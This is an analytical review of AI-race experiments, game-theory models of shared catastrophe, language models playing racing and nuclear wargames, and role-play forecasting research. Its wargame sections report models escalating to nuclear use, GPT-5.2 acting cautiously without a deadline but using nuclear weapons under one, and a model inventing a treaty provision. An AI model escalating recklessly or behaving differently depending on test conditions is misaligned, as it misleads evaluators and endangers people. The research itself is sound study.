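The simplest strategies are to choose Safe every time or Unsafe every time. Over nine rounds, two Safe players would each earn 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, or 59 in total. Two Unsafe players would each earn 18 + 50 = 68. A lone Unsafe player would earn 21.6 + 100 = 121.6, while the Safe rival would get only 5.4. The totals for Unsafe players leave out the risk of a setback, which the table includes.

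| Average earnings | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two Safe players | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Each of two Unsafe players | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Lone Unsafe player | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe rival of a lone Unsafe player | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Fernández Domingos and Han derive the same values. Using the average of nine rounds introduces no error here because these earnings rise by the same amount each round.

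At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. Its payoff is 109.4 rather than 59 against a Safe rival, and 61.2 rather than 5.4 against an Unsafe one. Two Unsafe players also do slightly better than two Safe ones, so this version contains no real dilemma. At 60% and 90%, a player restricted to these two strategies does best by matching the rival, though at 90% the advantage of matching an Unsafe rival is only 1.4, or less than 3p.

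Real players could also mix their choices, which greatly changes the incentives. Suppose one player always chooses Safe and the other chooses Unsafe in just one round out of nine. The second player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback and earns an average of 99.4 instead of 59. A player who always chooses Safe is therefore easy to exploit at every risk level in the experiment.

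### Two predictions that failed

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Many timed out and some failed the comprehension test, which left 338 in the main analysis. To measure appetite for risk, the researchers had everyone choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed payment of 28 to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

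Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected the choice of gamble to predict how often somebody chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round onward, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% maximum risk and 56.4% of the time at 90%. Their choice of gamble did not clearly predict how often they chose Unsafe.

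The similarity is striking because a winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about a one-in-three chance of losing everything if they were in one group and a one-in-two chance if they were in the other. The risk level may still have had an effect. With samples this size, the true difference could be around six percentage points in either direction, and perhaps more, since partners influence each other.

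The scoring may also explain some of it. In a nine-round race, each additional Unsafe choice raises the winner's chance of a setback by about 7 percentage points when the maximum risk is 60%, and by 10 when it is 90%. A player who thinks only one move ahead may see little difference between those increases when the same move can turn a tie worth 50 into a win worth 100.

After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. Its players chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference.) The difference is barely statistically significant in simple tests, and it is not significant in regressions that account for partners' influence on each other.

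The groups also played on different dates and differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 43% of the 90% group and 23% of the 60% group. Nationality didn't clearly predict choices, but random assignment would have made the comparison much more convincing. On this evidence, a lower risk may have made people somewhat more reckless.

### Copying, catching up and the first move

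After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. They report each pattern as a coefficient *b*, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by e^*b*. The last column of the table shows how each coefficient would change a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe. The coefficients come from different versions of the regression.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | A 50% chance becomes |
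|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.863 | 70% |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.291 | 57% |
| Player is one step further ahead, after both chose Safe | −0.296 | 43% |

Copying the rival is the strongest of these. It also fits many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. People in those experiments often treat the other player as that player has treated them.

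Some of the apparent copying may have another cause. Suppose Anna likes to choose Unsafe and Ben copies her. Anna's Unsafe choices will then often follow Ben's, even if she ignores him. The preregistered model accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall than others. In that model, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice is 0.282, which narrowly misses statistical significance. The coefficient is 0.640 in the most similar version of the main regression. Pairing people with a computer that chose at random would measure copying properly, because the computer's choices couldn't depend on theirs.

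A participant's first move is a weaker predictor of later choices. Its coefficient falls to about 0.2 and is only marginally significant once the regression includes the rival's behaviour and the race position. The association could reflect momentum, as the researchers suggest, or simply that some people prefer Unsafe throughout.

The evidence for an effect of race position is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant in the version that excludes the first move. Players chose Safe only about 42% of the time, so both chose it in a minority of rounds.

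The pattern reverses after a player's own Unsafe choice. The coefficients then add up to about +0.17 for each step ahead if the rival had chosen Safe, and +0.21 if the rival had also chosen Unsafe. So if position made any difference, players in the lead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

Part of the difficulty is that players can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival. Cautious people therefore fall behind and then stay cautious, which could hide a real urge to catch up. A cleaner test would give one randomly chosen player a head start. If the other player chose Unsafe more often than people who started level, the headline claim would be much better supported.

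### The evolutionary model

Fernández Domingos and Han then asked which ways of playing would spread if people imitated successful players. Their model has 100 imaginary players and four strategies:

- **Always Safe**
- **Always Unsafe**
- **Conditionally Safe**, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous choice
- **Conditionally Antisocial Safe**, which starts with Unsafe and then copies in the same way

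The researchers work out or simulate what each strategy earns against each of the others. A player who earns *f* may then switch to the strategy of somebody who earns *g*, with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*g* − *f*))).

The number *β* determines how strongly differences in earnings affect whether one player copies another. If one player earns 40 and another earns 50, the first is almost certain to copy the second when *β* is 2, but the probability is only 52% when *β* is 0.01. Players also occasionally switch to a random strategy.

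When *β* is 2, Always Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, the strategy that starts Unsafe and then copies does best at 60%, and Conditionally Safe does best at 90%. Always Safe never does well, because a single Unsafe move beats it.

The success of Conditionally Safe at 90% depends on an odd rule that the player who finishes second faces no risk of a setback. Against a player who always chooses Unsafe, it loses half a step in the first round, then copies every Unsafe choice and stays half a step behind. Over nine rounds it earns 16.6, while the winner averages 11.8. Someone who chose Unsafe from the start would tie and average only 6.8. Deliberately finishing second is therefore the best reply, even though it means choosing Unsafe in eight of the nine rounds.

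This version of the model doesn't describe the participants well. It predicts that Unsafe choices almost disappear at 90%, but people made them more than half the time. The best fit has *β* at 0.01 and more random switching, so success has little influence on what players do. If all four strategies were equally common, Unsafe would make up half of all choices, which is close to the observed 56% to 64%. A model that predicts a nearly equal mix of strategies can therefore match three averages without capturing how people decide. The researchers also chose the strategies after seeing the data, so the model is better as an account of the game's incentives than as support for the findings.

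### When a catastrophe hits everyone

In the experiment, only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player can avoid the risk by losing. A catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI would also harm the company that came second. Fernández Domingos and Han list this difference among their study's limitations. It matters a great deal when applying the results to AI, but the direction of its effect isn't obvious.

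Suppose that a setback wiped out both players' earnings and also cost each of them a further amount *L*. The maximum risk is 10%, and if both players are Unsafe, a single draw decides the fate of both. For the two constant strategies, a player's average result is then:

| Player's choice | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 4.9 − 0.1*L* |
| Always Unsafe | 109.4 − 0.1*L* | 61.2 − 0.1*L* |

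If *L* is zero, Unsafe is still better in both columns. Han and colleagues similarly found that sharing the losses with rivals hardly changed behaviour in short races. If *L* is more than about 504, Safe becomes the better reply to a Safe rival. But against an Unsafe rival, the player can't make the catastrophe less likely, so *L* appears in both results and cancels out, and Unsafe remains better however large *L* is.

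*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds a full theory on this cancellation. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, each expecting the other to press ahead. Because each would suffer the same loss from a catastrophe whoever caused it, its size doesn't deter either of them. They may therefore deploy even when they expect to lose by it. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. As remedies, Tan proposes making the developer liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize.

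The cancellation holds only if one player's restraint leaves the risk unchanged. Suppose each Unsafe player added a separate 10% chance of catastrophe, much as each deployed system in Intelligence Rising gets its own safety roll. Two Unsafe players would then create a 19% risk, compared with 10% for one. Staying Safe would be worthwhile even against an Unsafe rival if *L* were above about 560. The dispute is therefore partly about the technical question of how much danger a second reckless developer adds.

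Other models give players more room for restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any moment, where a disaster would end both companies' profits. The risk depends on how far the leading company is ahead of safety research, so a leader can lower it by pausing. When the danger is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels, either all-out racing or the model's main form of restraint can be stable. At high levels, that form of restraint is stable but all-out racing isn't.

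In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for two states. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and find that both states prefer to pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough compared with losing. If they consider it less bad, the leading state may pause while the trailing state keeps racing because it still hopes to overtake. The experiment's title describes the same behaviour, but in this model it follows from the assumptions.

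Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for racing: each lab wants the prize, and each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. In one calculation, three racing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates programming to one that outperforms the best human experts. A rule shared by all three would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The prize accounts for roughly two-thirds of that difference in risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the calculation shows how incentives would work within that scenario and isn't independent evidence of the danger.

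In Gan's model, a lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partly. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed.

### From pairs of strangers to companies and states

The players could lose only a few pounds, which they had gained during the experiment. They had two minutes for each decision and no investors or voters to answer to, and because they were anonymous, they had no reputation to protect. They also knew the exact odds of a setback, which no AI company does. The share of people who chose Unsafe is therefore almost useless for estimating how often a company would cut corners.

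A tendency to respond to rivals' recklessness in kind is more likely to carry over outside the lab, because it appears in many other experiments and because companies and governments watch their rivals. It would also make early conduct important, since one developer's shortcut could give others a reason to take their own. But the evidence for it here is a correlation of uncertain size. Language models also played this game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), but their choices can't establish what human executives would do.

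Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. That may be good advice, but the experiment didn't test it, because every pair competed for the same prize under the same rules. A test could have some pairs split the 100 equally, whoever was ahead. If those pairs chose Safe much more often, that would be direct evidence that the prize drives people to take risks. Another group could play with a shared setback that also took money from bystanders, such as other participants or a charity, which would make the game more like the accidents people fear from AI.

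The players also saw their rival's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round. Developers know much less about each other's unreleased systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when progress becomes visible only after a delay, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic for companies that adjust their plans every few months.

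## Language models as players and opponents in these games

Finding people to play is the expensive part of nearly every game described so far. Language models are always available, can take any role and can also adjudicate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, point out that researchers can run hundreds of games between models in hours and change one detail at a time. A few dozen games with human players can take months.

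Computers have played games with fixed rules, such as chess, for decades. *Shall We Play a Game?*, a review of 100 works on AI in wargames by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, distinguishes these from open-ended games, in which players may try anything they can put into words and an adjudicator may respond in the same way. Software could hardly take part in open-ended games before language models.

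A model's moves might be evidence about people, if it imitates them well, or about how that model behaves. They might be evidence about neither if the model has lost track of the game or is reacting to incidental wording.

### Can the player follow the game?

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues published a study in which language models played the laboratory race between Safe and Unsafe development. Before interpreting any choices, they tested whether a model could follow the game, using 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model.

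| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Look up the earnings from one round | 100% |
| Score a finished race | 53.3% |
| Work out the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate expected earnings | 16.7% |

Qwen could recite the rules but often couldn't apply them as the race went on. Giving it the result from a calculator raised its overall accuracy from 52.1% to 75.6%. The main comparison with people used seven other models, most of which are probably better at arithmetic. But the team didn't give them the same test, so nobody knows how well each of them kept track of the race.

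Pham and colleagues also gave Qwen the same game in eight stories, with P and Q in place of "Safe" and "Unsafe". They set the model to always give its most likely answer, which removes most of the randomness. When P meant Safe, Qwen's play differed between a story and a plain, abstract version in six comparisons, by up to 34 percentage points. When Q meant Safe, all six differences disappeared.

The exact pattern may not mean much, because the researchers did not fully separate the choice of letters from the repetitions of the experiment. Qwen also failed the comprehension test for this version, updating the race correctly only 12.5% of the time. We can learn nothing about people from these moves, and very little about the model's attitude to safety.

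Even a helpful change of wording may have affected the models' choices. In another test, adding a card that spelled out the immediate consequences of each choice raised the share of Unsafe choices from 52.0% to 60.8%, though the margins of error overlap. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed. Most of the difference built up in later rounds, as each altered move changed the situation for the next one.

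### Similar averages, different players

The seven models then played two-player races, with 60 player records per model. The table shows how often six of them chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. The seventh, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, chose it at a rate between those of the other two Gemini models.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
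| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average on this measure is close to the human average, but it played differently. When the researchers predicted each choice from the history of the race, the rival's previous move carried 48% of the weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. They also compared all the races with eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none.

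Claude Opus 5 differed from people in the opposite direction, by being too consistent. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk of a setback was 10% and almost never when the risk was high. This is the best joint policy for two players who each stick to one option. A researcher who used Opus 5 as a substitute for people would conclude that a high enough risk stops a race, but the human players still chose Unsafe more than half the time when the maximum risk was 90%.

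Instructions about character strongly affected the models' choices. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive loved risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's own appetite for risk had hardly predicted their play. If a designer gives a model a personality, its play may therefore mostly reflect that description.

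Only two small OpenAI models played races with more competitors. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily, and the payoffs changed with the number of players, so these races can't show whether more competition makes a race more dangerous.

GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often in last place (33%) than when leading (20%), as the "falling behind" account predicts. But with the boldest characters, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than in last place (50%). The researchers suspect this is because Unsafe moves put players in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

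### A human council and an AI council

In December 2023, the National Security Institute at George Mason University gave the same Taiwan Strait crisis to two nine-member councils of senior American officials. People made up one council. GPT-4 played every member of the other and was told nothing about them except their job titles. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how the three turns went.

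In the game, an American destroyer broke down near Taiwan, and Chinese vessels surrounded it. The human council authorised limited lethal force to reach the ship. Later it ordered a cyber operation against Chinese jamming, sweeping sanctions and naval escorts for merchant ships. Players who remembered the "tanker war" of the 1980s suggested the escorts. The AI council told its commander to avoid offensive action and keep talking to China, and it imposed only narrow sanctions.

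Institute staff played China and responded to each council separately. China backed down against the people, but against GPT-4 it seized the Kinmen and Matsu islands and prepared to invade Taiwan.

This was one game, and Americans decided how China would react, so it doesn't show that toughness works or that GPT-4 would lose Taiwan. The Americans had also been exposed to some of the human council's discussions and may have responded to its mood as well as its decisions.

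The AI council's suggestions are more useful evidence. It recommended evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human players had considered. In the debrief, the players said they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if a staff member or an AI assistant had suggested them. GPT-4 also ignored some questions, which the organisers didn't repeat because they wanted to keep the game realistic.

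### A very reasonable Russia

The institute reversed the arrangement in November 2025, when fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries played against an off-the-shelf ChatGPT acting as Russia. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, gives the version as 4.0, which was old by then. The simulated crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

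Each turn, the AI had to weigh Russia's priorities, the interests of its institutions and the risk of escalation, then produce one national decision. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia blocked it with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. Some of the attachés wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the argument in public.

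Specialists on Russia who reviewed the game found the AI too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat or acted out of wounded pride. This was partly because the model played the character it was given, as in the laboratory race. The designers' instructions penalized escalation and did not describe Putin's temperament. The designers had also left out Russian military intelligence.

It also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Poland does not buy, and justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a maritime safety treaty that doesn't provide for one. The Latvian attaché caught the second error during play. A student rehearsing alone would probably have missed it and might have come away believing that the treaty allows such zones.

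The reviewers could judge whether the AI's moves were plausible, but because no human team played Russia for comparison, they could not tell whether it put the attachés under better pressure than an experienced human opponent would have.

### Snow Globe

The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, have experimented with models as assistants to human players. In-Q-Tel's Snow Globe software can also play allies or enemies, invent new events, adjudicate, or run a whole game without people. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a game held in April 2025.

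Six people worked on a strategy for a geopolitical crisis. Each could choose an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o with a particular outlook, such as "Pacifist", "Aggressor" or "Big Picture". Participants rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, so some participants evidently didn't answer. Four respondents would fit all the published figures.

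This evidence is encouraging but very thin. Everyone who answered also agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", but that doesn't show it was accurate. Only one participant, the one with the most experience of prompting AI, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

Brennan and colleagues argue that a model's habit of making things up, usually a fault, is useful in a wargame. An adjudicator has to invent outcomes nobody planned for, and their scenario used fictional countries. The argument seems right for a fictional country, as long as the inventions stay consistent, but it is much less convincing for a game about NATO and Russia, where players may take an invented gas contract for a real one.

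A model that both plays and adjudicates creates a further problem. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that the model's language then determines both what a character attempts and what happens as a result. Suppose real hackers would attack in 20% of turns and succeed in 30% of those attacks, so that 6% of turns contain a successful attack. If the model doubles both rates, 24% of turns will contain one. This fourfold exaggeration would be unintentional, and a reader of the final summary would have trouble finding it.

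### From "models escalate" to "when do they?"

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (January 2024), by Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, describes an experiment in which five models played national leaders. All five showed some escalation. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones in the experiment. Another 2024 study, led by Max Lamparth, found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

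Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a longer and more demanding game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the software occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

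| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. When one model took nuclear action, the opposing model de-escalated only 25% of the time.

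GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without one and lost all four of those it played against other models, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and won six of eight. Safety testers who set no deadline could have judged it a cautious adviser. Payne acknowledges that the games with and without deadlines used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

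In about 650 choices, none of the models picked any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the training text is the reason. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter others. Officials' private doubts are less likely to be published, so models see less of them.

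League and Dawson suggest a different cause, the goal of the game. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with a border dispute and let them set their own aims. The crisis ended without war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models started using these weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson can't say which difference from Payne's game mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

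One good proposal for testing whether escalation comes from a model's dispositions or from the game's rules is to have one fixed version of a model play the same scenario in four forms. The goals would be either assigned or self-chosen, and the moves either picked from a menu or free-form. A few hundred runs should be enough. If escalation mostly follows the assigned goal, the earlier studies measured their own rules more than the models' dispositions.

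The George Mason game suggests that models do not always escalate. GPT-4, which was among the models in the 2024 escalation study, was more cautious than the human players when it acted as an American council. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, the simulations mostly ended in stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining, and nuclear use usually stayed limited.

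Newer models can also react strongly to details that are supposed to be neutral. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) describes an informal test in which Claude Sonnet 5.5, playing the United States, struck China in 10 of 12 runs. When he swapped only the countries' names, it struck the United States in none of 12. A larger Claude model did not show this pattern in a related test, so the results do not show that Claude models in general favour Americans.

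*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a stricter design to isolate the effect of language. The researchers write nine rounds of rising tension in advance, and the model decides only the tenth. Its country alone has nuclear weapons, and a launch wins the game without any possible retaliation. Several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but they can respond more freely on a scale from 0 to 10 within a story. A developer who asked only the direct question could therefore mistake a refusal for restraint.

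The main change since 2024 is therefore that researchers need to know which model escalates, with what goal and in what wording, rather than just whether models escalate. On 3 December 2026, Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* announced a standard set of nuclear-policy scenarios, built with CSIS, for comparing models. Scale AI says it does not think AI should make nuclear decisions.

### What the models are useful for

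**Suggesting moves** is a fairly safe use, because people can check an idea before they act on it. The Taiwan game and Snow Globe both produced suggestions that the players had missed. But models' suggestions can also be unimaginative. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. A model that repeats history is little help in a crisis without precedent, such as one caused by advanced AI.

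Models could also play roles that organisers now leave unfilled. Nobody plays China or the allies in RAND's Day After AGI exercises, and a model could at least refuse an offer or leak a secret. Models could also serve as opponents for people rehearsing alone, who usually have none. The NATO game suggests that someone should check the model's facts, and that players should face several versions of an opponent, including an erratic one, so that they don't learn to expect Russia to act reasonably. It is still unknown whether players learn anything lasting from such practice.

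The strongest case for using language models in these games is to study AI advisers, because the model is then the subject of the research rather than a stand-in for a person. If a government plans to consult a model in a crisis, it should know whether a deadline or a country's name changes the model's advice. Testers have to use the same model, instructions and tools that officials will use, and repeat the test after every update. They should also include the officials, since a reckless suggestion matters much less if officials reliably reject it.

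**Replacing human participants** is the use with the weakest support, and running more games doesn't strengthen it. Suppose real leaders would escalate in 20% of crises and a model does so in 50%. The margin of error is about 31 percentage points after ten runs, which is wide enough to include the real rate, but only about 3 points after 1,000 runs, which could make a researcher confident in the wrong estimate. Using several models helps only if their errors differ, and many were trained on the same books, so their errors may be similar.

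Researchers can check models against a record of human behaviour. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a game about a crisis over Greenland, compares eight models' actions with those of states in real territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015. No such record exists for superintelligence or for nuclear war between states. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that people are strange, both as individuals and in groups. A model that matched typical human decisions would therefore still miss some of what people do. The laboratory race gives this some support, because its human players showed more variety than any of the models, even though they were all strangers clicking one of two buttons.

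## Do role-plays predict what real decision-makers do?

The best evidence on whether role-plays predict decisions comes from fairly small disputes that have already ended, including a nurses' strike and a quarrel between Iraq and Syria over a dam. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong described such disputes to people who didn't know how they ended and compared several ways of predicting the outcome.

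### Real disputes under false names

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise. Everyone received a description and a list of three to six possible decisions, and some people simply chose the one they thought most likely. Green also emailed 558 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, and 21 of them sent forecasts.

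The role-players were mostly students. Each read about one role and had to adopt it before reading about the dispute. In the nurses' dispute, two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator put on name badges and introduced themselves in character. If the two sides had not agreed after half an hour, they had to accept the mediator's help. The group's decision counted as its forecast.

Role-play forecasts were right 64% of the time, game theorists' 37% and unaided judgement 28%. Random guessing would have scored 27%.

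Commentators suggested that game theorists might do better on some kinds of conflict. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to predict. He also dropped a case about a drug company's board, because nobody had played the consumers on the other side. That was the only case where the game theorists had beaten the role-players, by 84% to 76%. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the remaining eight conflicts.

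| Dispute | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
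| Iraq, Syria and the dam | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Most people expect a different result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked their audiences how accurately each method would predict real decisions. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-playing novices and 30% for novices using their own judgement.

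A single role-play was wrong 38% of the time, but the most common decision across several sessions was correct in seven of the eight disputes. The game theorists' most common choice was correct in three. The error rate for single role-plays is a good reason to distrust the result of any AI game that people have played only once.

Armstrong had earlier reported a wider gap, 56% for role-play against 16% for unaided experts, across five situations. This doesn't independently confirm Green's first study, because 119 of that study's 158 role-plays came from Armstrong's experiments.

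### Why acting it out might help

*Role Thinking*, a 2011 paper by Green and Armstrong, tested the common advice that negotiators should put themselves in the other side's shoes. Across nine conflicts, students who thought about how each party would see the dispute predicted the decisions correctly 33% of the time, and naval postgraduates, whom the study treated as experts, 31%. Chance was 28%. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

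So knowing the roles doesn't seem to help much until people play them against each other. This may be partly because playing a role biases people, as holding it does in real life. In an experiment that Green cites, people learned which side of a legal dispute they would represent and then read identical papers about it. Each side thought a fair judgement would favour its own client. Role-players have this bias themselves, so they don't have to guess at it as an impartial forecaster does.

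The parties also react to each other, and small errors about each reaction add up. Suppose the outcome of a dispute depends on four moves, and a method predicts each with probability *q*. It gets the whole sequence right with probability *q*⁴. To reach 31%, *q* must be about 75%, and to reach 62% it must be about 89%. Acting out a dispute could therefore double accuracy while improving each step only modestly. (This is a simplification, since parties can reach the same decision by different routes.)

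Role-players also work in groups and may think for longer than somebody filling in a form. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, gives some reason to doubt that these differences explain the results. Collaboration didn't appear to affect accuracy, and game theorists who spent more time on a forecast did no better.

In the same thesis, forecasters who compared a dispute with similar past ones, a method called "structured analogies", were right 45% of the time. The method is less accurate than role-play but needs no players. It is less useful for superintelligence, which has no close precedent.

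### How far eight disputes can take us

The 105 role-plays in the 2005 table cover only eight disputes. Role-players predicted more accurately than game theorists in all eight, which would happen by luck about once in 256 times if the methods were equally good. It is much less clear how accurate role-play would be in a new dispute. If the eight were a random sample, average accuracy for similar disputes could be from about 45% to 79%.

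The disputes weren't a random sample. Green needed ones with good information and a known outcome, and he accepts that this may have excluded cases that suit game theory. The game theorists were unpaid volunteers, and there is no evidence that they built formal models, so the results reflect their judgement more than game theory itself.

A more serious objection for AI games is that forecasters chose from a list of outcomes. For six of the eight disputes, the list was compiled after the dispute ended. It could therefore have left out plausible outcomes that never occurred, which would have made forecasting easier. Role-players averaged 59% on those six disputes and 71% on the football and nurses' disputes, where the lists came first. There is thus no sign that late lists inflated their scores, although two disputes provide only a weak check. But a government facing an AI crisis has no list,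 and the actual outcome may be one nobody has thought of.

Armstrong, commenting in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), thought the design, if anything, favoured game theory. Green answered other commentators' concerns in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) and maintained that none threatened the main conclusion. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment in the two decades since.

The closest study, *Wisdom of group forecasts* (Önkal, Sayim and Lawrence, 2012), compared sales forecasting in groups whose members played company roles and groups whose members had no roles. Role-players stuck to their assigned positions, agreed less with their group's final forecast, and adjusted the computer-generated forecasts less. This confirms that roles change how people behave, but it doesn't show that acting out a conflict predicts how it will end.

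We think Green's results are a good reason to prefer several role-plays to one expert's opinion when a few parties are about to negotiate over something specific, but weak support for role-plays of a ten-year contest. Avin and colleagues cited this research in support of their AI game. In Green's experiments, the players' decision was the outcome, whereas players in the AI game had hundreds of possible actions and a facilitator decided what each one led to.

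### Students, negotiators and presidents

In Green's studies, students predicted what the leaders of a steel company and a military dictatorship did, despite having no experience of such roles. This is somewhat encouraging for AI games, because most of them also use players without experience of the roles they play.

Direct comparisons of students and practitioners are scarce. Two of the 22 groups in the nurses' dispute consisted of union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, whereas students usually finished within an hour. When Green asked the experienced groups what they would eventually have decided, both named the real outcome, as did 16 of the 20 student groups. Two groups are far too few to show a difference in accuracy, but their slower bargaining is relevant to AI games, many of which run out of time.

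In the steel dispute, Green gave the leading roles in some groups to people who considered themselves natural leaders or good with numbers. Five of those eight groups were right, and so were five of the other nine.

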